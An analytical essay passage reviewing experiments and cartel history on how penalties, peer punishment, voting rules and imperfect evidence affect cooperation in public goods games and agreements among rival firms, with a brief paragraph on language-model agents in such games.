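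Their account of the exclusion threat complicates the case for a visible next step. The town announced that it could exclude persistently late families but not after how many delays, and it had never excluded any. Deschamps and Pénin argue that this uncertainty helped, because parents could not work out the exact consequences of being late. Rivals in a shared agreement would find it harder to leave the threshold open, because each would suspect the others of bending it. Publishing every step removes the uncertainty, so the top penalty has to be severe enough to deter members who know exactly when it applies.

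#### Which studies test the reply?

Only the Asnières study tests a full graduated system. In the Haifa experiment, a tenth late pick-up cost the same as the first. Tenbrunsel and Messick compared different levels of penalty, but none rose with a member's record, and the Colombian villagers faced weak enforcement with no stronger penalties to follow. These three studies are evidence against a weak penalty that stays weak. They show what a graduated schedule might do in its early rounds, or if members didn't believe the group would carry out the later steps.

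Kube and Traxler's students played only once under each set of rules, so nobody could become a repeat offender. Posten and colleagues tested a message that accompanied the end of a penalty, and their results at least support the idea that people respond to the explanation as well as the amount. Van Klingeren and Buskens used penalties that rose with an offender's record, but they did not include a mild fine that never rose, the comparison needed to test the reply.

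A direct test would give some groups no penalty, others a small flat fine, and others the same small fine with a heavier one announced for the next offence. If the reply is right, first offences should be less common under the escalating fine than under the flat fine, and no more common than with no penalty. The researchers would then have to remove the penalties and see whether members still complied, because an escalating fine can make everyone's compliance look forced even if members don't treat it as a price for breaking the rules. The evidence from Asnières cannot show whether compliance would continue without penalties, because the charges stayed in force throughout the year that Deschamps and Pénin studied.

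## Does it matter who sets and carries out the punishment?

In Asnières, parents helped write the rule on lateness and the town enforced it. In other groups, members may punish one another directly, pay somebody else to do it, or vote on each case. They may choose the penalties themselves or have them imposed from outside. The arrangement affects what a penalty costs the group, who pays, and how offenders respond.

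### Punishment by other members

The best-known evidence that members can police one another comes from an experiment Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2000. After each round of a public goods game, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions stayed high instead of declining as they usually do. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, repeated the design with French students, who contributed an average of 15.5 of their 20 units over 20 rounds.

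Researchers have disputed for more than two decades whether peer punishment is worth its cost, partly because each experiment varied only one or two features of the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features together. Groups had from 2 to 20 members and played from 1 to 30 rounds. Each unit contributed to the common fund returned between 0.06 and 0.7 units to every member. In some groups, members could chat, see one another's earnings or reward one another. For each combination of features, the researchers ran one game with punishment and an otherwise identical game without it.

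The experiment ran in two waves. The first tested 320 conditions with one game each, and the second tested 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 games each. Altogether, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Share of money contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
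| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The efficiency scale runs from 0, what a group earns if nobody contributes, to 1, what it earns if everybody contributes everything. In the four-member game described earlier, where members earn between 20 and 32, a score of 0.71 would mean 28.5 each and 0.63 would mean 27.6. The average loss was therefore modest, and in the second wave it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

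In the games without punishment, efficiency roughly equaled the share of money contributed. If punishing cost nothing, contributions of 80 percent should therefore have produced an efficiency of about 0.80, but the groups reached only 0.63. Punishment seems to have raised efficiency by about 0.07 through higher contributions and lowered it by about 0.17 through its cost. These figures are rough, since some groups could also pay rewards.

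The effect varied widely between conditions. In the first wave, efficiency fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in one cluster of similar games, a loss of 44 percent, and rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in another, a gain of 43 percent. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 29 percent gain. The true range is probably narrower, because chance usually exaggerates the most extreme of many noisy estimates. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that real differences between conditions explained about a third of the variation in the effects, leaving about two-thirds to chance.

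They then used the first wave to build a statistical model that predicted how well a group would do with punishment. It accounted for 53 percent of the variation in the second wave. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions, and none of them beat the model. The academics' average prediction was hardly better than guessing the same number every time.

Whether players could chat was by far the most important feature in the model. Scrambling that information raised the prediction error by 60 percent. The next most important feature, whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the common fund, raised the error by 18 percent when scrambled. Punishment worked better in groups that could talk, which fits the fishery game run by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, where fines did badly among players who couldn't discuss what they were for. Longer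 games also made punishment more effective, but only if players could talk, and the benefit was smaller if they could see one another's earnings.

The amount each coin spent on punishment took from its target made almost no difference to the model's predictions. The size of a penalty may still matter, because this feature set only the damage per coin, and players decided how many coins to spend. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that their model may have missed a real effect. None of the 14 features was a graduated schedule, so the experiment can't show whether one would have reduced the losses.

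### Why punishing can cost more than it gains

Punishment destroys some of the group's earnings even when it reforms the offender. In the four-member game, every unit contributed adds 0.6 to the group's earnings. A player who spends 1 to take 3 from a free rider reduces those earnings by 4, so the free rider must later contribute about 6.7 extra units to make up the loss. In the earlier example, where three contributors each spent 2, the free rider has to contribute everything for two rounds before the group breaks even. Punishment this large in either of the last two rounds leaves too little time to recover the loss. A smaller first penalty takes less time to make up, provided that it changes the offender's behaviour.

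Retaliation adds to the cost of punishment. Fehr and Gächter's design protected punishers from it, since players could punish only once per round and couldn't track one another from round to round. Denant-Boemont and colleagues removed this protection in some groups by adding more punishment stages to each round. They divided 120 students into groups of four, which stayed together for 20 rounds, and varied what players learned before they could punish again. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from the contribution stage.

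| Stages of punishment per round | What players saw before punishing again | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One | No second chance to punish | 15.5 |
| Two | Who had punished the other members, but not who had punished them | 16.2 |
| Two | Who had punished whom | 10.6 |
| Two | Only who had punished them | 7.2 |
| Five | Who had punished whom, at every stage | 9.9 |

Players who saw only who had punished them could take revenge but could not tell whether anyone had neglected to punish a free rider. They contributed less than half as much as players who had one stage of punishment. Their average earnings were 19.94, almost the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. With five stages, the average player lost 41 percent of their first-stage earnings to punishment, in addition to what they spent punishing others. Earnings in these groups stayed below 20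 throughout, and some players seem to have saved their punishment for the last stage, when nobody could retaliate.

Each row of the table rests on only six groups. The gap between 15.5 and 7.2 is clearly statistically significant, but the one between 15.5 and 10.6 is borderline. The evidence on how retaliation harms cooperation is more detailed. Low contributors generally gave more in the next round after other players punished them. But among players who saw only who had punished them, those who suffered revenge punished less afterward, so free riders had less to fear.

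Players also took heavier revenge for heavier penalties. This favours starting with a mild penalty where members punish one another directly, because a small fine should provoke a small reprisal. However, the players chose the size of the first penalty themselves, so the situations that led to heavy punishment might have produced more revenge anyway. Companies and states usually know who has cut off their access or imposed a tariff on them, so the treatments with visible punishers are a better guide to their agreements than the anonymous ones.

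Some players also punish people who have done nothing wrong. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* (van Miltenburg, Buskens and colleagues, 2014) summarises research on this "perverse" punishment, which usually makes up between 5 and 25 percent of what players spend on punishing. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that the share varied greatly between participant groups from different places and reached 50 percent in some. They attributed differences in contributions between these places to perverse punishment. Players may be taking revenge on high contributors for earlier punishments, or trying to come out further ahead of them. They may also dislike people who seem too virtuous, or punish them by mistake.

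In some studies, high contributors gave less after being punished, while in others their contributions did not change. The motive to punish in order to come out ahead would be particularly strong among rival companies, since a company benefits from imposing a penalty that weakens a compliant competitor.

### Paying somebody else to punish

A central authority reduces both dangers, because a member fined by an inspector has no particular rival to retaliate against, and an inspector who applies a written rule has no reason to fine members who comply. However, somebody has to pay for the inspector, which is the second free-rider problem in the simulations by Couto and colleagues. Toshio Yamagishi described this problem in the title of a 1986 paper, "The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good".

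Suppose the four members can hire an inspector for 8 a round, which is enough to make them all contribute fully. If they share the cost equally, each pays 2 and ends the round with 30 instead of 32. A member who refuses to pay while the others cover the difference ends with 32. If everybody refuses, the inspector leaves, contributions stop and each member ends with 20. The temptation is smaller than in the original game, because a member gains only 2 by not paying for the inspector, compared with 12 by withholding a contribution. An agreement can also make paying dues a condition of membership, and a missed payment is much easier to spot than an unreported catch or training run.

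Peer punishment has a similar problem, since a member can save money by leaving the punishing to others. Denant-Boemont and colleagues found that players punished those who had been too lenient towards free riders, but contributions rose only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

The two systems also differ in when the group pays. Peer punishers pay only after a violation, so a group in which everybody complies pays nothing, while an inspector needs a salary even in years without violations. "Pool punishment", in which members pay into a shared fund that finances the penalties, also has a standing cost. Even so, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski reported in 2012 that participants in an economic experiment preferred it to punishing one another.

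Their preference does not show that pooling earned them more. Kube and Traxler's students did earn more under a weak central fine, but they paid nothing for monitoring, and a costly inspectorate could have used up much of that gain. In the simulations by Couto and colleagues, members were most willing to support an institution when it cost them little in periods without violations. A small permanent staff with the right to call in more inspectors after a breach would come close to meeting that condition.

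### How many members must agree?

A group with no independent authority can still prevent members from punishing on their own by requiring several of them to agree. Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested this with 184 students, who played in groups of four and changed partners every round. A student could pay 2 to take 6 from another member. Under the individual rule, every penalty took effect. The majority rule required at least two of the other three members to pick the same target, and the unanimity rule required all three. A proposal without enough support cost nothing, and the rest of the group never learned of it.

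| | Individual rule | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss for the target | 6, 12 or 18 | 12 or 18 | 18 |
| Cases in which the penalty lapsed | None | 58% | 81% |
| Contributions | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

The researchers had expected the majority rule to work best, because few students would agree to punish a high contributor. A quarter of all punishments targeted somebody who had contributed at least the average of the other members, and the majority rule did stop 91 percent of these. But it also stopped many penalties against free riders, and contributions were lower than when students could punish alone. Even under unanimity, contributions were higher than in games without punishment. The ranking of the three rules is somewhat uncertain, because the differences between them were not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis.

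The individual rule may also have done well because its penalties were graduated. More students objected when somebody fell further below the average, so the penalty tended to rise with the size of the violation. One objector could cancel the 6 units a student gained by withholding 10, and two could cancel the 12 gained by withholding all 20. Under unanimity, an offender lost either 18 units or nothing, which resembles a strict penalty that the group seldom manages to impose. The experiment can't separate the effect of smaller penalties from that of more frequent punishment, because the individual rule produced both.

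An earlier experiment by Casari and Luini had the opposite result. Their groups of five did better when two members had to agree on a punishment than when anybody could punish alone. Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that contributions under the shared rules were very similar. But individual punishment worked much worse in Casari and Luini's groups because more students punished high contributors.

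Requiring agreement means that some deserved penalties are not imposed, but it protects the group from members who would misuse the power to punish. This protection matters more among competitors, who have a motive to misuse that power, than among the Utrecht students, who rarely did. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also expect shared rules to work better in groups that, unlike their students, meet repeatedly and can discuss whom to punish. Members can also share responsibility for a joint penalty, which may make revenge less likely.

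### Do members respond better to penalties they chose?

In the fishery game, the groups that adopted their own penalties earned more than any others, and van Klingeren and Buskens found partial support for chosen penalties over imposed ones. Such comparisons can mislead because the groups that choose penalties may already be more cooperative. Suppose five of ten groups would contribute 16 units per member with or without penalties, and the other five would contribute 8. If only the first five vote for penalties, they will contribute twice as much as the others, even though the penalties have changed nothing.

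Researchers can deal with this by holding a vote in every group and then letting chance decide whether the result counts. But a vote can also change behaviour by giving members information. A member who sees most of the others vote for a fine learns that they probably intend to comply, and a conditional cooperator will then contribute more. This may be why Tyran and Feld's participants contributed more when they had voted for a fine that was too small to deter anybody. If so, they might have learned the same thing from a conversation.

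Robalo (2019), in *Institutional endogeneity and third-party punishment in social dilemmas*, designed an experiment that ruled out both explanations. In some groups, members decided by majority vote whether an outsider would administer penalties, and in others the experimenter imposed the outsider. Letting members vote on an outsider is the intermediate case that Ostrom's account of mild penalties left open. Outsiders punished significantly more when the experimenter had imposed them. Members responded more strongly to each punishment when they had chosen the system, so milder penalties were enough to reach a given level of cooperation.

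Robalo's result is some of the best support for starting with mild penalties in an agreement that its members have adopted. However, it concerns how much punishment a group needs to reach a certain level of cooperation, not whether chosen penalties produce more cooperation overall, and the penalties did not follow a graduated schedule. One plausible explanation is that members treat a small penalty as a reminder of their own decision if they voted for the system, and as a cost if it was imposed on them, though the experiment was not designed to establish this.

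People can also choose penalties by moving to a group that has them. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, participants repeatedly chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could do neither. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the design, reports that many participants at first preferred the group without sanctions. By the final rounds, about 93 percent had joined the group with sanctions, and average contributions were 18.3 out of 20.

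Selection can't fully explain this result. If only naturally cooperative people had moved, a large group of free riders should have stayed behind, but almost everybody ended up in the group with sanctions. The penalties, the rewards or the example of high contributors must have changed how some of them behaved. Because everybody in that group had chosen to join, the experiment can't show whether participants would have contributed less if the researchers had assigned them to it. The experiment also shows that people may accept penalties after seeing how they work, even if they would have rejected them at the start. Members of a real agreement can rarely compare groups with and without penalties, since there may be only one agreement to join.

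Voting can also improve the rules themselves. Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote on whether members could punish high contributors. Some free riders favoured allowing it, but a majority always voted against it. The ban itself prevented this perverse punishment, and an outsider could have imposed the same ban without a vote. So when a self-governing group outperforms one with imposed penalties, it may be because its members knew better which rules they needed, as well as because they cared more about rules they had made. Officials drafting an agreement would only need to consult members about the rules if the advantage came from members' knowledge, but would need to give them a real say if it came from having chosen the rules.

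Researchers have run similar experiments with AI language models in place of people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let copies of a model choose between groups with and without sanctions. Copies of some models settled almost entirely in the group with sanctions, though they mostly rewarded one another and rarely punished. Contributions collapsed among copies of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six agents write and vote on their own rules. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although their rules included a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a simulated fishery drafted laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. These experiments are not good evidence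 about how companies would vote, because the agents are poor substitutes even for the people in laboratory games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a punishment stage raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the agents' contributions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that no model he tested matched human contributions at the end of a public goods game. Swapping the order of two listed actions changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. A company's vote would also depend on its investors, its lawyers and what it could lose to its rivals, none of which were part of these experiments.

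## What if violations are hard to detect or disputed?

Members and inspectors sometimes accuse somebody who complied. Take a group of five whose members all keep the rule for 20 periods, and suppose that each member runs a 2 percent chance of a false accusation in every period. An agreement enforced by a grim trigger survives only if all 100 chances pass without an error. The probability of that is

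0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

The agreement will more likely than not have collapsed by the end of the seventh period, although nobody has broken the rule.

The same group should expect about two false accusations in the 20 periods. Under the ladder of 4, 20 and 60, the accusations cost 8 in total if they fall on different members, and cooperation continues. Occasionally the same member is accused both times and pays 4, then 20, which raises the average cost to about 15. A flat fine of 20, large enough to deter violations from the start, would cost the group 40.

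A single accusation is also weak evidence. Suppose one member in a hundred violates in every period, and the group detects half of these violations but also wrongly accuses 2 percent of compliant members each period. The first time a member is accused, the chance that they are a habitual violator is only about 20 percent, because compliant members are much more numerous. The chance rises to 86 percent if the group accuses the same member again in the next period, and to 99 percent after a third accusation in a row. Fines that start low and rise steeply match the strength of this evidence.

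When violators are common, a mild first fine mostly benefits the guilty. If one member in five violates habitually, 86 percent of first accusations are correct. Errors can also repeat. An inspector who misreads a member's unusual equipment will probably misread it again next year, and that member's penalties will rise even though the member did nothing wrong.

### Mistakes, excuses and confessions

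Leniency towards mistakes also lets deliberate violators claim they made one. A fishing crew that overfishes on purpose can blame a faulty scale, and a company that hides a training run can blame a clerk. The ladder punishes each of them only lightly the first time, and a member that plans to exploit this gains 16 on average.

A group can count only recent violations, so that a false accusation does not count against a member for years. If each violation drops off the record after five periods, the average loss from false accusations falls from 15 to 11. But a deliberate violator can then violate until the group catches it, comply for five periods and start again, which raises its average profit over 20 periods from 16 to about 50. Clearing the whole record after five clean periods is slightly stricter, because each new violation keeps the earlier ones on the record for at least five more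 periods. A habitual violator that carried on would escape detection five times in a row only 3 percent of the time, so five clean periods are good evidence that it has stopped, though they don't show that it won't start again.

The group can also require better evidence. Suppose it imposes a penalty only if two independent checks both find a violation. Each check catches half of all violations and wrongly accuses 2 percent of compliant members. Requiring both means catching only a quarter of violations, so the fine has to rise to 40, but false accusations fall to 0.04 percent. The table compares the rules, leaving out the cost of the checks.

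| Rule | Fines on five compliant members over 20 periods | Average profit of a deliberate violator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fine of 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Ladder of 4, 20 and 60, permanent record | 15 | 16 |
| Same ladder, violations expire after five periods | 11 | 50 |
| Flat fine of 40, two checks must agree | 1.6 | 0 |

On these figures, a second check protects innocent members far better than a mild first fine does, and it leaves cheating unprofitable. It works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and it doesn't help a member that broke the rule by accident. That member would pay 10 on average for each slip under the last rule, compared with 2 for a first slip under the ladder. Better evidence therefore weakens the argument that graduated penalties protect the falsely accused, but not the argument that they protect members who break rules by accident.

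Treating self-reported violations more mildly than discovered ones helps with accidents, but only if the penalty for confessing is lower than the expected penalty for staying silent. Mild first fines leave little room for that discount. Under the ladder, a member with a clean record who stays silent pays 2 on average, so the group would have to charge less than 2 for a confession. A deliberate violator could then gain 10, confess and come out ahead.

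The group could instead charge 40 for a discovered violation, and ask a member that confesses to give up its gain of 10 and pay a fine of 4. A member that stayed silent would then pay 20 on average, and one that confessed would give up 14, so neither would profit. In a reporting agreement, a late but complete report gives up at least part of what the member gained by hiding the information. But an innocent member has nothing to confess, and each false accusation would cost it 40. Leniency for self-reporting therefore works best when the evidence for discovered violations is good.

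### Punishing on poor evidence

These calculations assume that the group applies its rule as written. In experiments where players punish one another, they often punish more when they know less about what others contributed. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), had 192 students in Bonn play ten rounds of the four-member public goods game described earlier. Each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

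Before punishing, each student saw a figure for what every other member had contributed. In some groups the figure was always right. In others it was right 90 percent or 50 percent of the time, and the rest of the time the computer displayed a random amount. The students knew these odds. Students in another set of groups saw figures that were right half the time but had no option to punish.

The researchers expected doubt to make students more reluctant to punish. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests the same. The students punished more often instead:

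| | Figures always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 50%, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to punish that students used | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% | None available |
| Units spent per punishment | 2.20 | 2.07 | 1.84 | None |
| Average contribution out of 20 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Efficiency, rounds 1–5 | 42% | 48% | 12% | 54% |
| Efficiency, rounds 6–10 | 69% | 44% | 8% | 34% |

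Over all ten rounds, groups with the worst information achieved 10 percent of the possible gains from cooperation if they could punish and 44 percent if they couldn't. Even a 10 percent error rate seems to have mattered, because groups with that rate did not become more efficient over time, as fully informed groups did. However, the gap between these groups and the fully informed ones in the second half was only borderline significant.

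Wrongful punishment caused much of the harm. For each punishment point they received, students who had contributed less than their group's average gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while those who had contributed the average or more gave about 0.5 units less. These reactions did not differ significantly with the quality of the information, so high contributors did not seem more forgiving of a penalty when the punishers had poor evidence.

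The students punished more mildly when they were less certain, much as a graduated schedule does with a first accusation, but this didn't solve the problem. Grechenig and colleagues concluded that a group should impose the full penalty when it has enough evidence and none when it doesn't, because intermediate penalties are likely to be worse than either. This counts against a mild first fine. But players got new labels every round, so they couldn't combine several doubtful signals about the same person, and combining such signals is the main advantage of keeping records. The results are easier to reconcile with a first step that records an accusation without penalizing the accused.

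### Mild and severe punishment with false records

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied both the severity of punishment and the accuracy of the information. They put 339 students at the University of New South Wales in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which gave each member 10. In half of the treatments, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of being recorded publicly as no contribution. Students who kept their tokens were always recorded correctly, so every error harmed a compliant player, as in the example of the five members.

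Some groups could not punish. In others, each token spent on punishment took three from its target, up to what the target had earned from the game in that round. In the severe version, each token took six, with no such limit.

| | No punishment | One token takes three | One token takes six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Contribution, 10% false records | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
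| Earnings, accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Earnings, 10% false records | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, average earnings rose with the severity of punishment. With false records, groups earned the least under the milder punishment. They earned less than the 20 tokens a round they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished, while full cooperation would have earned them 30. They clearly earned less than groups under severe punishment, which earned about as much as groups with no punishment. The evidence that they earned less than groups with no punishment is weaker, since the difference was not significant in a direct test of group averages (p = 0.319) but was significant in a regression on all the decisions.

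Based on contributions and earnings, punishment under false records reduced each player's earnings by about 5.7 tokens a round in the mild version and about 4.5 in the severe version. Each token spent on punishment took less from its target in the mild version, but students had to punish more than twice as often to sustain even a lower level of cooperation. This is the best experimental evidence that mild penalties can lead to greater losses than severe ones when records are unreliable.

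However, the mild punishment did not become heavier for repeat offenders. It resembled a graduated schedule that stays at its first step, except that players chose each penalty themselves. The records also appeared in random order, which made it hard to follow one person from round to round. A graduated schedule might have imposed heavier penalties on persistent non-contributors while sparing members who suffered an occasional error.

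Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors who were punished after a false record were less likely to stop contributing than other punished contributors, perhaps because they could see what had misled the people who punished them. Showing accused members the evidence against them and letting them challenge it might therefore reduce the damage of a wrongful penalty.

The records in this experiment never missed a violation. When violators usually escape punishment, harsher penalties may not make up for it. In a public goods experiment, Sousa (2010) found that penalties could not promote cooperation when free riders were rarely punished. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe studied a game in which one player could take from another and a third party with uncertain evidence decided whether to punish. Potential violators responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment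 was, but not to its size. The usual advice to raise the fine when detection is poor may therefore fail, even though the deterrence condition treats the size and likelihood of punishment as interchangeable.

Heavier fines can also make members check less. Li and colleagues describe an irrigation game by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer can steal water and another, waiting downstream, can pay to monitor him. If the fine goes up, the second farmer needs to monitor less often to deter the first, so theft may hardly fall. Suppose a check costs 1, catches a thief half the time and earns the monitor 5 when it does. Checking is worthwhile only if the other farmer steals at least 40 percent of the time, whatever the fine. Reducing the cost of a check or raising the reward for catching a thief would lower that figure.

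### Inconsistent penalties

Disputed cases can also lead to unequal treatment. *Procedural justice in punishment systems* (van Prooijen, Gallucci and Toeset, 2008) reports two experiments with a group trust game. Participants cooperated less when only some members would face punishment for defecting than when everyone or no one would. The researchers attributed this to a weaker sense of belonging to the group. Graduated penalties punish the same act differently depending on a member's record, so members need to see that the record explains the difference. A group that accepts one member's excuse and rejects another's without explanation risks a similar drop in cooperation.

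Small biases may be enough to undermine enforcement. In *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023) put 144 students in groups of four for two blocks of 20 rounds. Students could punish each other in only one of the blocks. Some groups shared a field of study, while others had two psychology and two pedagogy students. In 15 percent of rounds, a student privately received no money and could not contribute, so the others couldn't tell inability from selfishness.

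Punishment raised contributions by 16.6 percentage points in groups of students from a single field, but by only 4.5 points in mixed groups. In mixed groups, students punished members from the other field in 20.2 percent of cases and members from their own in 17.7 percent, whether or not the person had contributed. This small difference may not fully explain why punishment raised contributions less there. Punishment in mixed groups also depended less on whether a member had contributed, which gave members less reason to contribute. Firms from rival countries might show a much stronger bias than students of psychology and pedagogy.

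Letting a majority decide on penalties can help. Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* that punishment by vote led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not records were accurate, mainly because contributors were punished less. In the experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, majority voting also blocked most penalties on contributors but reduced contributions, so the benefit may depend on how much wrongful punishment there would be without a vote. A vote cannot correct a false record that every voter has seen.

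### Punishing when nobody has cheated

A group that accepts every plausible excuse has a different problem, which *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses in a model of cartels. Firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. They all see the market price but not each rival's output, so a low price could mean that a firm overproduced or that demand fell. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement.

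A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if, at the agreed output, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the greater risk of a price war. No firm then has a reason to cheat, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand caused it. They still have to carry out the price war, because if they excused low prices, overproducing would no longer risk a price war and firms would start doing it.

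In their worked example, a normal week has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off a price war that lasts ten weeks. Although no firm cheats, the firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of all weeks at low profits. The penalty falls on all of them because they cannot tell which rival to blame. But it ends after a fixed period, so no firm has to prove its innocence before cooperation resumes.

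Green and Porter noted that firms could make the price war longer the further the price fell, which would be a penalty graduated by the seriousness of the violation. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who developed the theory, found a reason to prefer rare but severe penalties, according to Pearce's account quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). A milder penalty has to cover a wider range of outcomes to deter violations, and the wider range is worse at separating good conduct from bad.

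Suppose violating gains a member 10 a period, and a narrow trigger penalises compliant members in 1 percent of periods and violators in 21 percent. Violating raises the risk of a penalty by 20 percentage points, so a penalty of 50 cancels the gain, and compliant members lose an average of 0.5 a period. A wide trigger that penalises compliant members in 10 percent of periods and violators in 40 percent would need a penalty of only about 33, but compliant members would lose an average of 3.3 a period.

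This reasoning favours strict penalties when the group judges each period separately. If the group keeps a record for each member, it can reserve its heaviest penalty for repeated accusations, so fewer cases trigger that penalty. The mild first penalty still applies to many doubtful cases, so it should do very little harm to innocent members.

People may also find it hard to end a penalty on their own. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study that tested Green and Porter's theory, found that permanent price wars described players' behaviour better than temporary ones. An agreement that relies on members to decide when to forgive could therefore end up with nearly permanent penalties, unless its written rules set an end date for each one.

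## How have penalties worked in agreements among rival firms and among states?

Firms in real cartels seem to have been slower to punish than the laboratory players whose price wars became permanent. Cartels harm customers and are mostly illegal. No court will enforce their agreements, so members have to deal with cheating on their own.

### Cheating in cartels

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of US cane-sugar refiners, operated from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. According to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, it never fixed prices, quotas or market shares. Its Code of Ethics set common rules of trade that made secret discounts easier to spot.

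Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, used detailed notes of the refiners' weekly meetings to study how members dealt with cheating. Refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent, partly because of their contracts with selling agents. Members used the meetings to interpret the rules, explain actions that others might mistake for cheating and decide whether anyone had cheated. When a refiner had given a forbidden discount, the others mostly matched it and did not abandon the agreement.

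Matching a cheater's discount can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a refiner sells 100 bags at a profit of 1 each, and a secret discount of 0.2 per bag wins it 50 more sales from its rivals, raising its profit from 100 to 120. Once the rivals match the discount, the customers return and the refiner's profit falls to 80, less than it earned by complying. The rivals lose money too, but far less than in a price war, and they can stop as soon as the first refiner does. Larger discounts bring larger penalties without anyone agreeing on a schedule. Matching works only if the rivals find out quickly, which is why the rules on open pricing mattered.

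The refiners were not unusual. A research summary from the American Economic Association reports that cheating in OPEC and other cartels is common and often goes unpunished, although textbook models predict that the threat of a ruinous price war will prevent it altogether.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted about eight years on average. Eighty percent exchanged figures on sales, production or prices so that members could check one another, and some hired an outside firm to collect the figures. A third had a rule for compensating members when sales departed from the agreed shares. Only 19 percent are known to have carried out a punishment.

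The compensation rules worked much like an automatic penalty. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the producers that had fallen short. A member that sold 110 against a quota of 100 would buy 10 from the others, whether it had cheated or misjudged demand. Nobody had to prove intent, so the rule avoided the disputes that make penalties on doubtful evidence harmful.

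In one study, cartels with compensation rules were significantly less likely to break up, and cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. This doesn't prove that retaliation caused the collapses, because a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish. In a cartel of pipe makers, the market leader ABB cut prices by 20 percent in major markets after a smaller producer, Løgstør, refused its terms. The dispute was as much about the agreement as about cheating, and the members kept meeting. The study also doesn't show that threats are useless, since almost every cartel in it had some threat of retaliation in the background.

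Cheating seldom ended cartels. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the end of only six of the 81 cartels mainly to cheating, while antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent. The sample contains only cartels that were caught, and it probably misses many that collapsed within months. Their earlier review of many studies, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), also concludes that cheating is a smaller problem than either competition from firms outside the cartel or the need to renegotiate as conditions change. The vitamin B6 cartel, for example, gave up after China's share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, which no penalty on the cartel's members could have prevented.

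### A code without penalties

The US chemical industry tried to regulate itself with almost no penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40 to 58 percent, and a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

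Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress in an annual report that the chief executive signed. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of the main study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. It relied instead on helping slow members and embarrassing them in front of other executives. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

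King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions data that US factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable companies that stayed out.

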